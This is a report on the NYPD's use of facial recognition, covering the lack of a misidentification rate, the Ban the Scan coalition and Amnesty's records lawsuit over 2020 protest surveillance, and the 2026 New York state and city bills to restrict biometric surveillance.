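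Without an error rate, nobody outside the department can tell how often its reviewers approve the wrong person, or whether they do so more often when the suspect is Black. Nobody can count the people whom detectives investigated because of a false match but never arrested, either. Neither S.T.O.P. nor the NYPD can show whether wrongful arrests are common or rare.

To calculate a useful misidentification rate, the NYPD would have to record what later evidence showed about each person it named as a possible match. Court results would not be enough, since judges dismiss cases for many reasons, including missed deadlines, as in Ahmed's case. Georgetown's researchers found that the NYPD made 2,878 arrests after facial recognition searches in its first five and a half years using the technology. If 1% of those were arrests of the wrong person, there would be about 29 such arrests, and at 10% there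 would be about 288. The published evidence does not show which figure is closer.

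## Ban the Scan: the coalition, its lawsuit and its bills

S.T.O.P. wants lawmakers to ban police use of facial recognition outright, and it does not think the city needs an error rate first. Since 2021 it has pressed for a ban through Ban the Scan, a campaign started by Amnesty International and now shared by a coalition of New York groups.

### The launch

On January 26, 2021, Amnesty, S.T.O.P. and their partners held an online press conference and called on the city and the state to outlaw government use of facial recognition. The partners named in Amnesty International USA's announcement, *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021), included the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the Legal Aid Society, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Action Network and the Immigrant Defense Project. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, and Brad Hoylman,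 a state senator, also took part. S.T.O.P. was a leading local partner. Albert Fox Cahn spoke for it, and the announcement listed him as a press contact beside Amnesty's own officer.

The campaign asked the state to pass Senate Bill S79, which Hoylman had introduced with Assemblymember Deborah Glick. The bill would have barred law enforcement from using biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. The campaign also asked the city to ban all its agencies from using facial recognition, but no one on the City Council had introduced such a bill.

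The campaign's website offered a petition and a tool for sending comments to the NYPD. The POST Act required the department to review public comments on its draft surveillance policies until February 25.

### A ban or rules

At the launch, Cahn argued that a false match sends police after an innocent person, and that any encounter with police can be deadly, especially for Black New Yorkers. He cited Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after an NYPD officer put him in a chokehold.

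The campaign's other main objection is to what police can do with a correct match. Cahn accused the NYPD of using facial recognition to track Black Lives Matter protesters. Daniel Schwarz of the NYCLU said the technology lets the government track "where we go, and who we meet." Jose Chapa of the Immigrant Defense Project feared that police might share facial recognition data with immigration authorities. Williams called the technology "a digital stop and frisk," which would reproduce the biases of the police who use it.

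Amnesty International adds that facial recognition violates privacy because companies collect people's photos without their knowledge or consent. That objection is strong against Clearview AI but weaker against the NYPD's usual gallery of arrest and parole photos.

The NYPD defends keeping the technology by citing the limits in its policy, under which a match is only a lead and trained staff review it. The policy also permits uses that few people would oppose, such as identifying a missing child or an unconscious patient, and a full ban would end those too. Supporters of regulation can also argue that a law could address specific abuses, for example by forbidding searches for protesters or requiring independent evidence before a witness sees a suspect's photo.

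One state bill would create a task force to recommend rules for facial recognition but would not restrict its use in the meantime. Biometric Update called this approach "a cautious middle path" that aims to let the state benefit from innovation while protecting residents.

The disagreement is largely about whether rules can control the police. New York's experience supports S.T.O.P.'s position on this point. Officers kept using Clearview after a trial ended, and a detective later received a Clearview match from a fire marshal despite the department's limits on outside photos. Officers could also break a ban, but a ban is easier to check because any search would violate it, and an auditor would not have to judge whether a detective had good enough grounds.

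A ban would also leave some crimes unsolved, but the public cannot tell how many without a tally of the technology's successes.

### The records lawsuit

In September 2020, Amnesty filed a FOIL request for records about that year's Black Lives Matter protests to find out how the police had used surveillance at them. The NYPD rejected the request and then an appeal. In July 2021, S.T.O.P. and the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan sued on Amnesty's behalf.

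According to Biometric Update's *Rebuffed by NYPD, Amnesty sues to learn biometric surveillance details*, the groups wanted to know what surveillance technology the NYPD had bought, what it cost and how officers used it. Besides facial recognition, they asked about drones, sound recorders, software that recognizes people by their walk, and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to collect information from nearby phones. They also asked about donations from the New York Police Foundation to pay for such equipment.

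The NYPD objected that the request was too burdensome. It originally covered more than 30 million documents, ID Tech Wire reported, but after the groups sued, the two sides negotiated the number down to about 2,700. In 2022, Justice Laurence Love of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled for Amnesty. He found that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" the department's argument about the burden, according to Bronx Times' *NYPD must hand over 2,700 surveillance docs on 2020 BLM protests*.

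Amnesty describes the ruling as an order to disclose more than 2,700 records. But Love let the NYPD either release each document or explain specifically which FOIL exemption applied to it, according to Engadget's *NYPD must disclose facial recognition procedures deployed against Black Lives Matter protesters*. Biometric Update's *NYPD to produce biometric monitoring of protesters* notes that he set no deadline.

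The groups published their initial findings in November 2025, a little over four years after the suit began. Amnesty calls it a five-year lawsuit, counting from the original request.

### What the documents show

The groups' press release mixes quotations from police records with paraphrases and accusations. The quotations are the strongest evidence because readers can judge them without relying on the groups' interpretation.

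According to Amnesty, a report about two men at the New Year's Eve celebration in Times Square on December 31, 2019, prompted a facial recognition query. The person who made the report said that the men had no women with them and "were not dancing like everyone else," and that one of them had been "yelling on his phone in a Middle Eastern language."

Amnesty and S.T.O.P. say that the NYPD racially profiled the men and wrongly targeted them. The quoted words support much of this charge, because they describe no crime and include the men's language among the reasons for suspicion. Police had good reason to take tips seriously, since New Year's Eve in Times Square is an obvious target for an attack, but speaking another language is not evidence of a threat. Nothing in the quotation would meet the current policy's standard for searching for a suspect.

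But the quotation comes from the report that prompted the search and does not include the officers' reasoning. The groups also cut part of the quotation and do not say whether the search produced a name or what happened to the men afterward. The prejudice may have begun with the person who made the report, but the police are still responsible for the decision to search.

Amnesty says that on the same day the NYPD used facial recognition to target people who had described Times Square in slang on social media. One post read "NYE in Times Square is da BOMB." The groups call this a dangerous violation of free expression that ignored cultural context. An officer might reasonably look twice at "bomb" on that night, but anyone who read the whole sentence should have recognized it as praise. If police then searched for the writer's face, human review had failed before they used the software. JURIST's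 *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal ‘surveillance abuses’* (2025) says only that officers reviewed the posts. JURIST, a legal news site, otherwise mostly repeated the groups' claims and included no reply from the NYPD.

The protest cases are harder to judge. According to Amnesty, the NYPD used facial recognition on June 5, 2020, to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" online. The groups call the post hyperbole, but police could also have read it as a possible threat, and three words are not enough to tell which it was. Two days earlier, police had looked into someone they called a "controversial protestor on twitter." Amnesty says police acknowledged there was no threat or emergency but decided to keep monitoring the person's accounts. This is more troubling as surveillance of political speech, although Amnesty does not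 say officers ran a facial recognition search.

In another case, from February 2020, the NYPD "seemingly identified and arrested" someone for graffiti reading "FTP," a common abbreviation for "fuck the police." The groups call this selective enforcement against a critic. But graffiti is a crime, so the NYPD's rules would allow a search for the culprit whatever the message. To prove selective enforcement, the groups would need to show that police made less effort to find people who had painted something else.

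In the press release, the groups also say that the NYPD stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 because it found the error rate too high, a claim that bears on S.T.O.P.'s separate suit over accuracy. If so, the department once had the kind of figure its critics have sought for years, and stopped collecting it while continuing to use the technology. This may be the most damaging finding, but the groups neither quote the document nor give the rate. They also do not explain what the NYPD counted as an error, which could mean a list of candidates that omits the right person or, very differently, the arrest of the wrong one.

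The groups also say the NYPD had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition between 2019 and April 2020, and was spending at least $100,000 more each year. They say officers worked with the US Marshals Service to hire an unnamed facial recognition company to watch a private Instagram account, in violation of department policy.

The groups chose their examples from more than 2,700 documents to illustrate abuse. Such examples can prove that questionable searches happened, but not what share of all searches they made up. Amnesty gives no count either, and refers to "frequent use" in one sentence and "several occasions" in another.

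S.T.O.P. is also fighting for a much larger set of records. In 2023 and 2024 it filed 13 requests with the NYPD, on subjects including protest surveillance, Clearview AI and the Domain Awareness System, the department's network of cameras, sensors and databases. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) reported on October 26 that the department's failure to comply could put Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch in contempt of court. This case is separate from Amnesty's and could reveal more about facial recognition because the requests go beyond the 2020 protests.

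### The bills

By 2026, Ban the Scan had grown to 27 organizations. Its steering committee includes Amnesty, S.T.O.P., the NYCLU, Legal Aid and the digital rights group Fight for the Future. *Your face is not a serial number*, on the coalition's website, refers to seven bills but lists six: four in the state legislature and two in the City Council. Each state bill has separate Senate and Assembly numbers.

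| Bill | Whose use it would restrict | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| S5609 / A1045 | Police across the state | Went to the Senate Codes Committee in February 2026 |
| S8223 / A6363 | Landlords across the state | On the coalition's list of active bills in 2026 |
| S8004 / A6211 | Public accommodations across the state | In a Senate committee in December 2025 |
| S9643 / A6720 | Schools across the state | Passed the Senate in June 2026 |
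| Int 0213-2026 | Public accommodations in the city | Has majority sponsorship and the mayor's endorsement, but no reported Council vote |
| Int 0428-2026 | Residential buildings in the city | Went to the Council's technology committee in March 2026 |

Only the first bill, S5609, would bind the police. Sponsored by Senator Julia Salazar, it would prohibit police departments and officers from acquiring, possessing or using biometric surveillance systems. Biometric Update's *New York senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance* lists narrow exceptions, including mobile fingerprint scanners and the state's DNA database. People could sue for damages if the police violated their rights under the law.

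Despite its broad ban, S5609 leaves open the possibility of regulated use. It would create a twelve-member task force, including technical experts and representatives of police and civil rights groups, to study the technology's accuracy, benefits and harms. The task force would recommend whether police should be allowed to use it and under what rules. According to BillTrack50's *NY S05609*, its report would be due between January 2029 and January 2030. S5609 would make police stop searching before the task force deliberates, whereas the study bill would let them continue while its own task force does so.

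S5609 has made little progress. The Senate's Internet and Technology Committee once approved it 5 to 2, and on February 25, 2026, sent it to the Codes Committee, which handles criminal law. In September, FastDemocracy's *S 5609* still listed that as the bill's last action. A bill with the same title reached the same committee in May 2024, according to Open States' *S 1609*, but the Senate never passed it. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so S5609 will have to start again if it hasn't passed by then.

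The schools bill has gone further, passing the Senate 38 to 22 on June 1, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09643*. It would prohibit biometric identification in schools except for specified purposes. The state bill on public accommodations was still in the Senate's investigations committee when Smith & Moses' *S8004* recorded its status. Brian Kavanagh sponsors the landlord bill in the Senate and Latrice Walker sponsors it in the Assembly, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Ban on Biometric Surveillance by Law Enforcement (S5609 Salazar / A1045 Glick)*.

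The city bill with the most support is Int 0213, sponsored by Council Member Shahana Hanif. It would stop stores, arenas, concert venues and other public accommodations from identifying customers by face, voice, fingerprint, iris or gait. Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that the bill would also bar businesses from selling or sharing such data and let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation.

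The campaign's main example is Madison Square Garden, whose owner, James Dolan, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue. In one case, staff at Radio City Music Hall turned away a mother chaperoning a Girl Scout troop because she worked at a law firm that was suing the company. A Garden spokesperson replied that people have always recognized each other's faces and now do it electronically. But no doorkeeper could memorize the faces of every lawyer at every opposing firm.

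The supermarket chain Fairway defends facial recognition by arguing that repeat shoplifters raise prices for everyone, according to Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*. Hanif worries that customers' data could reach immigration authorities, but acknowledged to reporters that this danger is still theoretical. The other Council bill, Int 0428, would ban facial recognition in private residences, where landlords advertise it as a convenient and secure way for tenants to get in.

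Int 0213 had 28 co-sponsors by August 14, 2026, a majority of the 51-member Council. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration backed it that month, but Speaker Julie Menin, who strongly influences which bills come to a vote, had not endorsed it. In November, Mamdani endorsed the bill himself in an interview with WIRED, calling it an "important response" to practices like Dolan's. S.T.O.P. and its coalition partners applauded him on November 5.

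The endorsement does not commit Mamdani to a ban on police use. Int 0213 would not stop a store from recording ordinary video, or a detective from running a facial recognition search on a frame of it. The coalition says it also wants to ban city government from using facial recognition, as it demanded at its launch, but it lists no bill number for such a ban.

Mamdani supported a ban on police use of facial recognition when he was an assemblymember. The New York State Assembly's *A01045 Summary* lists him among the co-sponsors of the Assembly version of S5609. As mayor, he appoints the police commissioner and could tell the department to stop using facial recognition without a new law. In November 2025, shortly before he took office, Amnesty and S.T.O.P. asked the mayor's office to commit to that. In February 2026, a month into his term, the NYPD issued a policy that keeps the technology.
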